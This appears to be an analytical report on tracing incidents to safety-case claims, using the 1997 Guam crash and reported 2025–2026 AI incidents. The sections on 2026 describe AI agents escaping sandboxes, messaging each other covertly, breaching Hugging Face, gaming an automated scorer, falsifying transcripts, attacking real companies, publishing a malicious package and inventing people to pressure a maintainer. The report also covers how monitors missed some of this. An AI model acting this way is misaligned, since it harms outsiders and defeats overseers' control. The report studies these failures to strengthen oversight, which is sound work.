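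After an incident, investigators could use such figures to decide what to check first. But seven of the eight lie between 62% and 73%, so they give little guidance on the order. The estimates changed little when Barrett and colleagues repeated the process ten times, which shows that the model was consistent, though its estimates could still be wrong.

### From the incident to the claim

Greenwell, Strunk and Knight (2004), in *Failure Analysis and the Safety-Case Lifecycle*, argue that investigations often reveal less than they could about flaws in the safety argument. They propose a framework that uses the life cycle of the safety case to guide the analysis. Combining this idea with the three kinds of defeater gives a procedure:

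1. Establish what happened.
2. Check whether it fell within the scope of the safety case.
3. Find the lowest claim that it contradicts.
4. Decide whether it rebuts a claim, undermines the evidence or undercuts a step.
5. Follow the effect upwards through the argument.
6. Look for other claims that rest on the same assumption.

An air crash illustrates each step. On 6 August 1997, Korean Air flight 801 descended too early on its approach to Guam and hit a hill, killing 228 of the 254 people on board. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) had installed software at Guam to warn air traffic controllers about low-flying aircraft, but it gave no warning. Greenwell and Knight examine why in *What Should Aviation Safety Incidents Teach Us?*

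The software was working as configured. Its designers meant it to monitor everything within 55 nautical miles of the radar, but it had raised so many false alarms that staff suppressed all warnings within 54 miles. That left a ring one mile wide, less than 4% of the area. Investigators simulated the flight's approach without this setting and found that the software would have warned controllers 64 seconds before impact. They judged this enough time for controllers to alert the crew and for the crew to respond.

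**Scope.** The software was meant for airliners on final approach. But someone defending a safety case for the original settings could argue that it didn't cover the software as the FAA was running it. That might save the safety case, but it would also mean that nobody had made one for the system controllers relied on. An incident outside the scope therefore raises the question of who allowed people to use the system that way.

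Greenwell and Knight don't write out a full safety argument for Guam, but part of it might have gone like this. Aircraft won't fly into the ground near the airport, because software will alert controllers to any aircraft that is too low. The software can do this because it watches the whole area, and it watches the whole area because engineers have checked its settings. The crash contradicts the top claim, but from that investigators learn only that something went wrong. To find out what to fix, they need to trace the failure down to the lowest claim, that engineers have checked the settings.

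Sometimes every lower claim is true and the one above them is false. In *A Taxonomy of Fallacies in System Safety Arguments*, Greenwell, Knight and colleagues found an argument that could fail this way in a preliminary safety case for European airspace. The argument was that the whole airspace was safe because each region was, but it didn't cover handovers of aircraft between controllers in different regions. If two aircraft collided during a handover, investigators could check every regional claim and find them all true. The mistake would be in the step that combined those claims, which needed a side-claim about handovers.

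Guam offers examples of all three kinds of defeater. The suppressed warnings rebut the claim that the software monitored the whole area. An inspection in May 1997 failed to mention the suppression, and this omission undermines the inspection as evidence that the settings were correct. An earlier inspection in 1995 did record the suppression, but only as an "informational" item that required no action. It is true that an inspector visited, but the inspector's own note undercuts the inference that the software must therefore work.

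A false statement low in the argument may not have supported the claim above it. In a European safety case for flying aircraft closer together vertically, Greenwell and colleagues found four premises offered as evidence that the design of pilots' training was valid, only one of which was relevant. An incident that contradicted one of the other three would not weaken the support for the claim, although it would draw attention to how weak that support already was.

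Tracing the effects of a change through a large safety case is slow. Jaradat, Bate and Punnekkat, in *Using Sensitivity Analysis to Facilitate The Maintenance of Safety Cases*, call maintaining a safety argument painstaking, because a change in one part affects others that depend on it. *A Systematic Approach to Safety Case Maintenance* attributes many engineers' difficulties to their lack of a methodical way to trace these effects.

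**Other claims.** The FAA had been warned about these settings in 1994. After a crash at Dulles airport near Washington, investigators found wrong settings in the same kind of software there and asked the FAA to review every site. The FAA reported in January 1996 that it had done so. The inspector who noted the suppressed warnings at Guam had visited during that review, but nobody corrected the problem. After the Guam crash, the FAA checked 192 systems and found two with improper settings. In January 1998, a Learjet crashed near Houston, where the software was using a minimum altitude of 100 feet instead of 402, the same type of error as at Dulles.

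Greenwell and Knight blame an assumption common to all these cases. The FAA let each of its 193 sites change the software without anyone analysing how the change would affect safety. Correcting the settings at one airport repaired a claim about that airport but left the assumption in place.

Many companies may use the same AI model, so one false assumption about it could affect all of their safety cases. Barrett and colleagues' checklist for developers includes comparing the assumptions of different safety cases, but companies can do little of this at present. In *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) imagine a robot maker that uses a frontier AI agent to write code for its products. The robot maker would benefit from a safety case for the underlying model, but they find that frontier developers don't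 currently provide one. If the agent's code caused a robot to injure someone, the robot maker could trace the failure through its own argument only as far as the point where that argument relies on the model.

Investigators may also disagree about where the fault lies. Greenwell and colleagues had two reviewers read the case for flying aircraft closer together. One marked 15 flaws and the other 18, but only four were the same. They differed partly because one reviewer stopped marking repeats of a mistake he had already noted. But they also disagreed about which passages were ambiguous, with each finding two. It would be sensible to have at least two people trace a serious incident separately before comparing results.

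### When one safeguard fails and another holds

The suppressed software was one of several barriers against a crash at Guam. The radio signal that guides pilots down at the right angle was out of service, and the crew knew it. A cockpit device called out the altitude, but the crew largely ignored it. The copilot and flight engineer could have challenged the captain but didn't do so in time. Any one of these barriers would have prevented the accident if it had worked.

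If the copilot had spoken up and the captain had climbed away, the claim that the software monitored the whole area would still have been false, but the incident would not have contradicted the claim that aircraft won't fly into the ground. Quite possibly, nobody would have investigated the software.

The same can happen with an AI assistant that has two safeguards. Suppose the safety case claims that a filter blocks 99% of harmful requests and that a monitor catches 99% of those that get past the filter. Only one harmful request in 10,000 should then get past both, and the top-level claim is that at most one in 2,000 will. After an incident, tests show that the filter blocks only 96%. The claim about the filter is false, but one harmful request in 2,500 gets past both, so the top-level claim is still true.

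But this is right only if the monitor still catches 99% of the requests that get past the filter. If those requests are harder for the monitor too, and it catches only 90% of them, one request in 250 gets past both, and the top-level claim is false. To check this, investigators need the monitor's success rate on the requests the filter missed, not its overall success rate.

*Safety Case Development* mentions the same condition for equipment with two parallel channels, which are sufficient only "so long as the lanes fail independently". The two barriers at Guam may not have failed independently, because false alarms may have disabled both. Staff suppressed the ground software because of false alarms. Greenwell and Knight suggest that false alarms may also be why the crew ignored the device in the cockpit, since such devices were known for them over Guam.

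A safeguard can also create a danger. In June 1999 two Boeing 747s passed within 600 feet of each other over China because a system designed to prevent collisions had failed. This contradicts a common assumption in arguments from redundancy, that a broken safeguard merely fails to help. If an AI agent's safety case relied on a monitor that could shut down other software, the case would also need a claim that the monitor won't shut down something essential.

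Developers could add a claim that near misses can contradict, such as "at least two independent safeguards are working at all times". One confirmed failure of the filter would contradict this claim if it left only the monitor working, even if the monitor caught the request. The developer could keep the top-level claim while restoring the promised second safeguard.

### Misuse and the attack that didn't happen

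In misuse cases, investigators often need to know what the attacker would have achieved without the AI system, as well as what happened. They need both to test Goemans and colleagues' claim that the system would not uplift attackers in any realistic setting, even without safeguards. A criminal who breaks into a bank with the system's help might have broken in anyway, perhaps a week later.

"Without the system" can also mean either that the attacker had no AI at all or that they used a competitor's model. Suppose three companies sell equally capable models, each of which would let a novice carry out a serious attack. Each company can truthfully say that its own model made no difference, since the novice could have used one of the other two, even though the three models together have greatly increased the danger. A safety case therefore has to state its baseline. Comparing the system with no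 AI at all makes the claim easier to test in experiments and prevents developers from excusing themselves by citing each other's models.

Barrett and colleagues also warn against using "uplift" in a stricter sense near the top of the argument than lower down. A developer might show in tests that novices don't become as skilled as professionals, then claim that the system gives attackers no meaningful help, even if it lets them work much faster.

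### The espionage campaign of 2025

In *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign*, published in November 2025, Anthropic reported that a Chinese state-sponsored group, which it called GTG-1002, had used Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, to attack about 30 organisations. The targets included technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and the attackers got into a small number of them. Anthropic estimated that AI did 80 to 90% of the work, with people making perhaps four to six important decisions in each campaign. It detected the activity in mid-September and spent ten days investigating, banning accounts and notifying those affected.

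Some security researchers disputed how much this showed. Kevin Beaumont criticised Anthropic for publishing no indicators of compromise, the technical traces that let other organisations check for the same attackers. Dan Tentler, founder of the security company Phobos Group, doubted that attackers could get so much more out of these models than everyone else could. The attackers had relied heavily on widely available hacking tools, and most of their attacks failed. Anthropic itself said that Claude sometimes exaggerated or made up findings, including login details that didn't work. The company also had to correct the attack speed it had reported, from thousands of requests per second to thousands of requests, often several per second.

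Even if Anthropic's account is entirely accurate, it's hard to find a published claim that the campaign contradicted. The company's scaling policy, its rules for managing dangerous capabilities, had no formal threshold for cyberattacks at the time. It listed the ability to enhance or automate sophisticated, destructive cyberattacks as something to keep investigating. Espionage can be sophisticated without destroying anything, so the campaign might not have contradicted even a claim that Claude lacked this ability.

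The best candidate for a contradicted claim is the one from Goemans and colleagues, if Anthropic had adopted it for Claude Code. The attack certainly took place in a realistic setting. Claude's safeguards were on, but that wouldn't matter, because a system that uplifts attackers despite its safeguards would presumably do so without them. But the template counts only a move to a higher tier of attacker as uplift, and a well-resourced nation state is already in the top tier. If GTG-1002 belonged there, nothing it did with Claude could count as uplift. The separate claim about novel attacks wouldn't clearly apply either, because the degree of automation was new but most of the methods weren't.

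The share of the work that AI did doesn't show how much uplift it gave. Consider two invented campaigns by the same group, each against 30 organisations. Without AI, 20 people work for six months and get into three. With AI, two people work for one month and get into four. The difference between three and four could easily be chance, but the labour has fallen from 120 person-months to two. That would be a large uplift in scale and hardly any in skill. The 80 to 90% share that Anthropic reported is consistent with such a reduction in labour, but also with an agent that did a lot of work the group didn't need.

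To test a claim about uplift, investigators would need to know how many people GTG-1002 used in earlier campaigns, how long those campaigns took and how often they succeeded. Intelligence agencies may have some of this information, but Anthropic probably doesn't. The organisations the attackers breached could help show whether the decisive steps came from Claude, from ordinary tools or from a person. An experiment could also have skilled testers attack copies of similar networks, with a random half allowed to use Claude. This would measure uplift for the testers, and a side-claim would have to justify applying the result to GTG-1002.

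The campaign is easier to trace through an argument based on safeguards. If Anthropic had claimed that Claude would refuse to take part in such attacks, the campaign would contradict that claim. It would support a claim that monitoring eventually detects such attacks, but count against a claim that monitoring detects them before the attackers break in.

### The records that tracing needs

Claude Code can run on several models, so anyone using the campaign to test a claim about one of them would first have to know which model the attackers used. The table lists the main records that an investigation of an AI incident needs.

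| Record | What investigators can learn from it | How it can mislead them |
|---|---|---|
| Model version, tools and instructions | Whether the incident fell within the scope | The product keeps its name while the developer changes the model behind it. |
| Safeguards in force | Whether a safeguard failed or someone had turned it off | It lists the settings that staff intended, not the ones in use. |
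| Full transcripts, including the agent's commands and their results | Which steps the system carried out, and what people asked it to do | The model describes something it never did. |
| The person or agent responsible for each action | Whose behaviour the incident is evidence about | Several agents and a person share one account. |

The college would have needed most of these records to investigate. Without knowing the agent's version, it couldn't have told whether the developer's tests applied to its agent. Without reliable attribution, it might have blamed the agent for something the student typed herself. The transcript would show how much the student knew, from the questions she asked and the mistakes she corrected.

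Good records also let investigators repeat part of an incident, as they did when they simulated the approach to Guam with the warnings no longer suppressed. A developer could rerun a transcript on the same model with a different filter and see whether the filter would have blocked the request. The developer would have to rerun it many times, because a model can respond differently to the same request. It would also have to keep the old model and enough of the surrounding software to run it.

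A rerun is less conclusive for misuse than it was for the aircraft. The hill would have been in the same place whether or not the controllers had a warning, but an attacker whose request fails can try another. If the new filter blocks the original request in 98 reruns out of 100, the developer knows how the filter handles that request but not whether the attacker would have given up.

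## What the agent incidents of 2026 refuted

Investigators can trace an incident to a claim only if someone has made the claim. In late July 2026 OpenAI, Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) each discovered that AI agents had targeted real organisations during tests of the agents' hacking abilities. All three had relied on assumptions about what the agents could reach or would do, but mostly stated them only afterwards.

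OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) was the nearest thing to a published standard. It requires a model with "High" capability to have safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm before deployment, and at the "Critical" level the requirement also applies during development. Without a limit fixed in advance, "sufficiently" has the same weakness as "unacceptable" in Goemans and colleagues' template. The deployment rule also didn't cover the model behind most of the July attack, because it was an internal model that OpenAI never meant to release.

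### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

Between 11 and 13 July, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the production systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets. They ran their own code on its servers and downloaded four private code repositories. According to the technical report OpenAI published on 26 August, each agent was meant to work in a sandbox, an environment cut off from the internet and OpenAI's other systems, and could fetch software packages from an internal service. OpenAI had switched off the filters that normally block cyberattacks to measure the models' full abilities.

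The implied safety claim was that agents in these tests could not reach the internet. Agents reached it on 8 July, but the claim had already been false for weeks. OpenAI's investigators later found that agents in training had reached the internet through the package service on 26 May, and that an internal team had noticed disallowed internet access at about that time.

The next warning came on 27 June, when a monitoring tool raised an alarm about agents scanning the internal network. Responders traced the activity to a hacking test and saw that agents were using the package service to pass messages, but the on-call staff advised that the test could continue. On 4 July the agents took the service down by overloading it. Staff found signs that an intruder had gained administrator control, so they rebuilt the service and restored it on 6 July. Less than 47 hours later, agents were on the internet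 again. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes these events as signs that the company missed and failed to act on.

A safety case has to separate claims about monitoring from claims about response, because the alarm on 27 June worked and people decided not to act on it. In July the monitoring failed too. Agents were on the internet for 11 days before the 19 July alert that led OpenAI to them, and by then Hugging Face had found the intrusion itself and made it public. OpenAI connected the agents to the intrusion on 20 July. This would refute a claim that staff will contain an escape before it harms outsiders. It can't show that OpenAI missed a deadline, because OpenAI had published no time limit for containing an escape.

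METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, examined the agents' behaviour with Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that roughly 1,200 agents that OpenAI meant to keep apart found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined the attack. Their communication refutes a second implied claim, that the agents worked in isolation from each other.

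OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, so the great majority took no part. But that share is a poor guide to the risk, because a single agent's discovery was enough to let the others in. The 700 agents that took part shared stolen credentials and divided up the work, so their actions were closer to one large incident than to 700 small ones.

### The limits of the investigation

Redwood Research's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) is the same report, so there was only one outside investigation. Three people spent six days at OpenAI. The company limited them to the period from 26 June to 13 July, which excluded the escape in May and the later attacks on OpenAI's own systems. The investigation did not cover the effectiveness of the safeguards, the extent of the damage or the planned repairs. OpenAI could also remove non-public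 information from the report, but METR says the company removed nothing important to the conclusions except where the report notes it.

The investigators had about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long (a token is roughly a word or part of one). They delegated much of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that took part in the attack. They warn that its judgement was much less reliable than a human researcher's. They estimate that their data covered a little over 90% of the agents' activity on the main message board.

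The investigators' findings are good evidence that the isolation failed and of how the agents reasoned. Nobody asked them to assess OpenAI's repairs, so their findings are no evidence of whether those repairs will work.

OpenAI writes that the agents were looking for the solutions to their exercises, but METR concludes that they were mainly trying to learn how the automated scorer worked so that they could fool it. If METR is right, keeping the answers off Hugging Face would not have removed the motive.

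METR's and OpenAI's accounts also differ on whether agents tampered with the records. METR found that agents had falsified small parts of about 7% of the transcripts, apparently as experiments. OpenAI writes that none of the falsification attempts it observed affected the logs its graders and monitors see. The two may be describing different records. The falsifications METR found were all small and obvious, but they at least weaken the claim that monitors can rely on the transcripts.

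### What the agents were trying to do

OpenAI calls the incident an outlier, caused by a rare combination of impossible tasks, persistent agents and messages between them. The impossible tasks clearly mattered. OpenAI's version of the test has 898 exercises, including 198 that no model has ever solved, and 93% of the exercises that agents discussed on the message board came from those 198.

Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, objected to people calling the agents "rogue". Common Dreams' *Calls for Guardrails Grow as OpenAI Discloses 'Unprecedented' Autonomous Cyber Attack* quotes her as saying that these people were confusing autonomy with a faulty reward function in a system working on a task it had been given. OpenAI calls the actions misaligned with the goals of the assigned tasks.

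This dispute affects a trustworthiness argument, which depends on why a system behaves as it does, but not the claim about the sandbox. A sandbox is supposed to contain an agent regardless of the agent's goals, and this one failed to do so.

The incidents left several claims unrefuted. OpenAI reports no effect on its customers' data or its products, so a claim limited to those would still stand. A claim about GPT-5.6 Sol is harder to defend because OpenAI sells that model. A GPT-5.6 agent with its filters off ran code on a Hugging Face server. This refutes any claim that the model itself would not take part in such an attack, but not a claim about the product with its safeguards on.

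### Anthropic's misconfigured tests

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports on a search of 141,006 test runs, which the company began two days after OpenAI's disclosure. In six of the runs, its model Claude had broken into real systems belonging to three organisations. All six were capture-the-flag exercises built by an outside company, Irregular. Anthropic had told Claude in the prompt that it was in a simulation without internet access. Because of a misunderstanding between the two companies, the machines were online, so Claude did not have to break out of the test environment to reach the real systems.

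Anthropic wrote the narrowest contradicted claim into the prompt, addressing it to Claude rather than to a reviewer who might have asked for evidence. Anthropic concedes that carefully validating the connections beforehand would have helped expose the mistake.

A misconfiguration explains how Claude reached the internet but not what it did there, and three models behaved differently:

- Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared a name with the fictional target. It did so in four runs, and in each it eventually recognised that the company's system was real but carried on.
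- Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package on PyPI, the public repository from which most Python software comes. Fifteen real systems ran it within about an hour.
- An internal research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application. It stopped when it realised that the company was real.

In July Anthropic judged these incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, meaning the fault lay more in the set-up than in the models' aims and values. It wrote that Claude had believed the targets were part of the exercise. In September Anthropic withdrew the strong form of that claim, which was based on what Claude said it believed in its chain of thought (the reasoning it writes out as it works).

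The change came from further tests on the original incident, not from a new one. Anthropic's researchers reran Mythos 5 from points in the original transcript and edited the evidence it saw. When they made it clearer that the environment was real, the model more often acknowledged possible harm, but its behaviour hardly changed. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. When the researchers showed the same outputs one at a time to fresh copies of Mythos 5, the copies were much more likely to recognise that the system was real. The researchers concluded that the model had interpreted the evidence in a way that let it continue the task.

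The same method weakened the most hopeful part of the July account, where Anthropic took some comfort from the internal model's decision to stop. When researchers reran the model from the point where it had stopped, it stopped again only about 5.5% of the time. Anthropic now says the original outcome may have been lucky.

How much the incidents damage a claim about Claude's good behaviour depends on how the claim is worded. All of the incidents contradict "Claude does not attack real systems". "Claude stops when it recognises that a target is real" is also false, because Opus 4.7 recognised that a target was real and did not stop. A developer could defend "Claude stops when it has reason to think an attack is unauthorised", because Opus 4.7 went ahead much less often when researchers added clues that nobody had authorised the attack. But this claim offers little protection to a company that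 an agent wrongly assumes is part of an exercise.

### The audit before release

Anthropic audits its models for signs of misalignment before release. It now says that this auditing "did not warn us that misalignment of this severity was present". This weakens any argument that a model is safe because it passed the same audit, even if the model has never been in an incident.

Anthropic has since built a simulated version of the exercises and added it to its pre-release tests. In the simulation, Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action in 82% of runs, compared with 31% for Claude Opus 5 and 33% for Claude Mythos 5.1. Anthropic warns against taking the absolute figures literally. The automated auditor tries to provoke bad behaviour, and the newer models acted harmfully only after correctly stating that the environment was simulated.

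Anthropic also claims that such behaviour is unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody asks Claude to carry out a cyberattack. Anthropic's own tests give some reason to doubt this. In simulated software and data engineering tasks that Claude could not complete inside its sandbox, Mythos 5 tried to get out in 59% of runs and the older Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 70%. Opus 5 did so in 15% and Mythos 5.1 in none. The claim is more credible for the newest models, although nobody knows how often customers give Claude an impossible task.

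Anthropic rated the risk from misalignment as "very low" for Claude Opus 5 in July 2026 and "low" for Claude Opus 5.5 in September. Neither model was involved in the incidents, so the incidents don't contradict either rating. They could still weaken both, to the extent that Anthropic relied on the kind of audit that missed the problem in Mythos 5. The change from "very low" to "low" doesn't by itself show that the incidents changed Anthropic's mind, since a more capable model might deserve a higher risk rating even if nothing had gone wrong. If the company had lost confidence in its audits, it would also have reason to revise the July rating for Opus 5.

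The incident that Anthropic's first search had missed came to light in August, while the company was collecting transcripts for METR. It happened in January and involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. The company then searched about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious. This much larger search is reassuring about incidents that leave obvious traces, such as web addresses, because its first stage looked for such traces.

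Anthropic stopped all its cyber evaluations on 23 July. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes later changes, including closer monitoring, hardened test environments and requirements for outside partners. METR has agreed to investigate for an initial eight weeks. It can look into more than it could at OpenAI because it has access to transcripts from outside the period of the incidents and to staff, who may share confidential information.

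### AISI's 122 runs

AISI had connected its agents to the internet and had the developers' filters switched off because it wanted to know what the models could do with the resources of a capable human attacker. AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 runs of a hacking exercise by seven models. In ten of those runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and invented several people to press the maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused, and AISI has found no resulting harm.

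AISI's assumption about how the agents would behave proved false. It had given them internet access so that they could download tools, and did not expect them to use it against people. It had not told them to avoid deceiving anyone, because such instructions seemed unnecessary for models with alignment training. AISI admits that it was slow to reconsider whether the risk was still acceptable as models improved. No claim about containment was refuted, but the claim that the sandbox protects AISI's other systems was barely tested, because the agents did not try to break out or attack those systems.

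Mythos 5 accounted for 17 of the 19 actions. Those 17 came from nine of its 43 runs (21%), compared with one of 35 runs (3%) for GPT-5.6 Sol. These percentages are not precise rates, because the runs were not independent. One agent left public messages offering to cooperate, with instructions for using its accounts, and later agents found and used them. Much of the total also came from one agent's sustained effort.

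The incident also suggests that the combination OpenAI called "rare" is less rare than it seemed. AISI's agents were persistent, some left messages for others, and in several runs a faulty prompt made the exercise appear to have no permitted solution. But seemingly impossible tasks can't fully explain the agents' behavior, because in some runs an agent behaved the same way when it had everything it needed to solve the exercise properly.

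A general security alert revealed the behaviour on 28 July, three days after it began. Staff stopped every run within an hour of the alert. The incident would have refuted a claim that AISI detects incidents within a day, but not a claim that it contains them within an hour of detection. AISI is now adding monitoring that can block actions during a test, stricter control of internet access, and checks that agents can solve each exercise by the intended route.

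### What a test without safeguards can show

OpenAI, Anthropic and AISI all point out that the public cannot use the models in the form they tested, which is a good defence of some claims but irrelevant to others.

An inability argument should be tested without safeguards. After July, no developer could argue that these models are unable to attack well-defended companies without human direction. Goemans and colleagues' risk models also leave out attacks that no human directs, such as the one on Hugging Face.

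Evidence about a model's inclinations carries over less directly. Anthropic's models had their usual safety training. Filters that inspect a model's output don't change what the model tries to do, but its instructions can. In a test that OpenAI designed after the incident, the model's tendency to attack outside infrastructure fell by a factor of more than 100 when it ran with the instructions and software of a commercial product. OpenAI calls the experiments preliminary, and it identifies the product as ChatGPT in one passage and as Codex, its coding agent, in another.

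The incidents did not test claims about the safeguards themselves, because the safeguards were off. Developers have tried to test these claims by running the safeguards on recordings of the incidents. OpenAI found that a second model, which reviews risky actions before an agent takes them, would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each recording tested. In July Anthropic claimed that its commercial safeguards would have blocked the behaviour. When it tested them on the three main incidents, the filters against cyberattacks blocked all three and the reviewer in its coding product would have stopped two. New monitors that read the models' reasoning afterwards missed the Mythos 5 incident, because the model insisted that everything was simulated and the monitors treated this as true.

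These results are encouraging but easy to overrate. Prompts that openly described a hacking exercise triggered the filters almost immediately, but an agent doing ordinary work wouldn't have such prompts. The filters also flagged over 40% of the steps when Anthropic gave them only the agent's actions, which is better evidence. Still, a recording cannot show what an agent would have done next if a safeguard had stopped it. Anthropic's reviewer normally lets a blocked agent keep working and choose another action, and these agents got into trouble by persisting.

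Testing a system is also a use of it, and a safety case limited to public deployment would not cover that use. A developer that turns off the filters for a test can't cite them as a reason the test is safe. In OpenAI's and Anthropic's tests, the argument for safety then depended on keeping the agents off the internet. AISI had given up that safeguard too, so the main protection for outsiders was the model's own good behaviour, which was one of the things the exercise put under strain.

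### OpenAI's repairs and the escape in September

In its August report, OpenAI replaced its implied assumptions with more testable statements. It wrote that high-risk workloads are "prohibited via technical controls from receiving direct or transitive Internet access". It also aims to notify staff within 30 minutes after its monitors flag worrying behaviour. If staff cannot establish within another 30 minutes that a serious alert is false, they are expected to pause the activity.

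On 20 September, less than four weeks after the first of these statements, a model in training used a configuration error to get limited access to the internet, according to *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, a summary of OpenAI's disclosure by the Chinese technology site IT之家. The escape refutes the statement if that run counted as high-risk; otherwise, OpenAI had drawn the category too narrowly.

This time the monitoring worked. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* reports that the system flagged the escape within 15 minutes and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later, while the run was still going. OpenAI then halted training and evaluation of its most capable models for 11 days. Because monitoring caught the escape after the barrier failed, a claim about the layers together could still be true. One success is limited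 evidence, particularly because an escape the monitors missed would not trigger an alert.

OpenAI has also replayed the July activity through the new system, which raised an alert about 30 minutes after the agents escaped and more than 30 hours before they breached Hugging Face. Those figures depend on which escape they are counted from. According to OpenAI's own timeline, agents reached a public website just after midnight on 8 July, about 76 hours before they first obtained data from Hugging Face's servers. The replay probably starts from a later escape, on the night of 9 July. More importantly, it shows only that an alert would have gone out, and when one did go out on 27 June, the test continued.

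OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (18 November 2026) describes a more cautious arrangement. OpenAI has introduced safety cases, trains frontier models without live internet access, and has its strongest models continually try to break out of the system. It no longer wants to rely on sandboxing alone, and monitors every internal deployment in which a model uses tools. Most of these claims are specific enough for an incident to contradict. For example, a single unmonitored internal deployment with tools would contradict the claim about monitoring.

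IT之家 reports that the company can also now stop a research workload's output within 35 seconds of a stop order. Engineers can test that figure in a drill. This ability would have made little difference in June, when nobody gave a stop order.

Twelve days later OpenAI published an essay proposing that developers show they have "sufficient" safeguards before their models pass successive capability thresholds. Free Press Journal's *ChatGPT Turns 4* reports that the first threshold would depend mainly on whether people can still monitor the models. Developers could measure that, though "sufficient" will need a definition.

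The table lists the main claims and what happened to each. "Implied" marks an assumption reconstructed from how the organisation ran its tests.

| Claim | Result | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: agents under test cannot reach the internet (implied) | Refuted | Agents reached it in May and again in July. |
| OpenAI: agents under test cannot communicate with each other (implied) | Refuted | About 1,200 of them did. |
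| OpenAI: safeguards "sufficiently minimize" severe risk before deployment (April 2025) | Untestable | "Sufficiently" needs a limit, and the main model was never deployed. |
| OpenAI: high-risk workloads have no internet access (August 2026) | Refuted, if the September run was high-risk | A model in training got limited access. |
| OpenAI: its commercial safeguards would have detected the July attack (August 2026) | Untouched | They were off, and the only evidence comes from later tests. |
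| Anthropic: the test machines have no internet access (prompts, 2026) | Refuted | The machines were online. |
| Anthropic: Claude believed that its targets were simulated (July 2026) | Weakened | Reruns suggested biased reasoning, and Opus 4.7 knew that its target was real. |
| Anthropic: audits before release reveal serious misalignment (implied) | Refuted | They gave no warning about Mythos 5. |
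| Anthropic: misalignment risk from Opus 5 is "very low" (July 2026) | Weakened, if it relied on those audits | No incident involved Opus 5. |
| AISI: agents will use the internet only to get tools for the exercise (implied) | Refuted | Agents targeted outsiders in ten of 122 runs. |
| AISI: the sandbox protects its other systems (implied) | Untouched | No agent tried to break out. |

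## The standard of evidence, and who applies it

When a monitor raised an alarm about OpenAI's agents on 27 June 2026, the staff on call needed to know how strong the evidence had to be before they stopped the test. They didn't need to work out which safety claim the agents had contradicted. People who respond to an incident have to decide whether to investigate it, whether to revise the safety case, and whether to stop or restrict the system. Evidence that is too weak to justify stopping a system may still be enough to justify an investigation.

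### How costs set the bar

A simple rule compares the cost of a measure with the loss it would prevent. Suppose that a measure costs *C* and would prevent a loss of *L* if the safety claim is false. If *p* is the probability that the claim is false, the measure is worth taking when

*p* > *C* / *L*

Suppose a false claim about a coding agent would lead to $20 million of damage if nobody acted. With invented costs, the standards of evidence are as follows.

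| Decision | Cost | Worth taking if the chance that the claim is false exceeds |
|---|---|---|
| Investigate the incident | $20,000 | 0.1% |
| Revise the safety case and repeat the tests | $200,000 | 1% |
| Suspend the agent for a month | $4 million | 20% |

If the chance is 5%, the developer should investigate and revise but not suspend. A false alarm wastes the money spent on the measure, and a missed failure costs the $20 million. If the possible damage were ten times as great, the chance needed to justify each measure would be a tenth as high.

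The figures in the table are based on the assumption that each measure would prevent all the damage, which overstates the value of the cheaper ones. An investigation doesn't prevent damage by itself, so it is worth paying for only if the result could change what the developer does next. The agent also keeps running during the investigation. If a false claim would cause $2 million of damage a day, a 5% chance that it is false means an expected $100,000 of damage a day. A developer that could pause the agent for $50,000 a day should pause it before investigating.

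Short pauses can therefore require very little evidence. Under the rule OpenAI adopted in August, staff must pause an activity after a serious alert unless they establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026), the rule covers evaluations and reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) in which models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol use tools. Suppose each pause costs $50,000 and an escape that nobody stops costs $10 million. Pausing for 200 alerts then costs as much as one escape, so the rule saves money if more than one alert in 200 is real.

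OpenAI's monitoring also adds an estimated 20% to the computing needed to run the monitored models, Help Net Security reports. False alarms can also lead staff to abandon a safeguard. At Guam, they had led staff to suppress the warnings that might have saved Korean Air flight 801. Staff may likewise stop following a rule that makes them pause for 199 false alarms before a real one.

The standard of evidence a developer applies also depends on who bears the damage. If an escape would cost the developer $1 million and other companies $9 million, a developer that counts only its own loss will think a $50,000 pause worthwhile only when more than one alert in 20 is real. Counting the full $10 million lowers the threshold to one in 200, so the developer's bar is ten times too high.

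The rule isn't much help for catastrophes. If the possible loss is $1 trillion, suspending the agent for $4 million is worthwhile when the chance that the claim is false exceeds one in 250,000. Nobody can estimate the chance with that precision, so the decision depends mostly on what people assume when the evidence is inconclusive.

### Who has to prove what

The developer initially bears the burden of proof, which Buhl and colleagues apply to decisions to develop a system as well as decisions to deploy one. After an incident, people often shift this burden to whoever is worried, without saying so.

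Suppose a board requires 95% confidence in a safety case's claim before it approves a release, and an incident then reduces its confidence to 80%. The claim is still probably true, but the board would not approve the release today.

The bar for keeping a system in use might reasonably be lower than the bar for releasing it, perhaps 85% instead of 95%, because customers may have come to depend on it. Taking a system away from a hospital, for example, could cause harm that would not have occurred if the hospital had never had it. A developer that sets both figures before release can't choose the second one to fit the incident.

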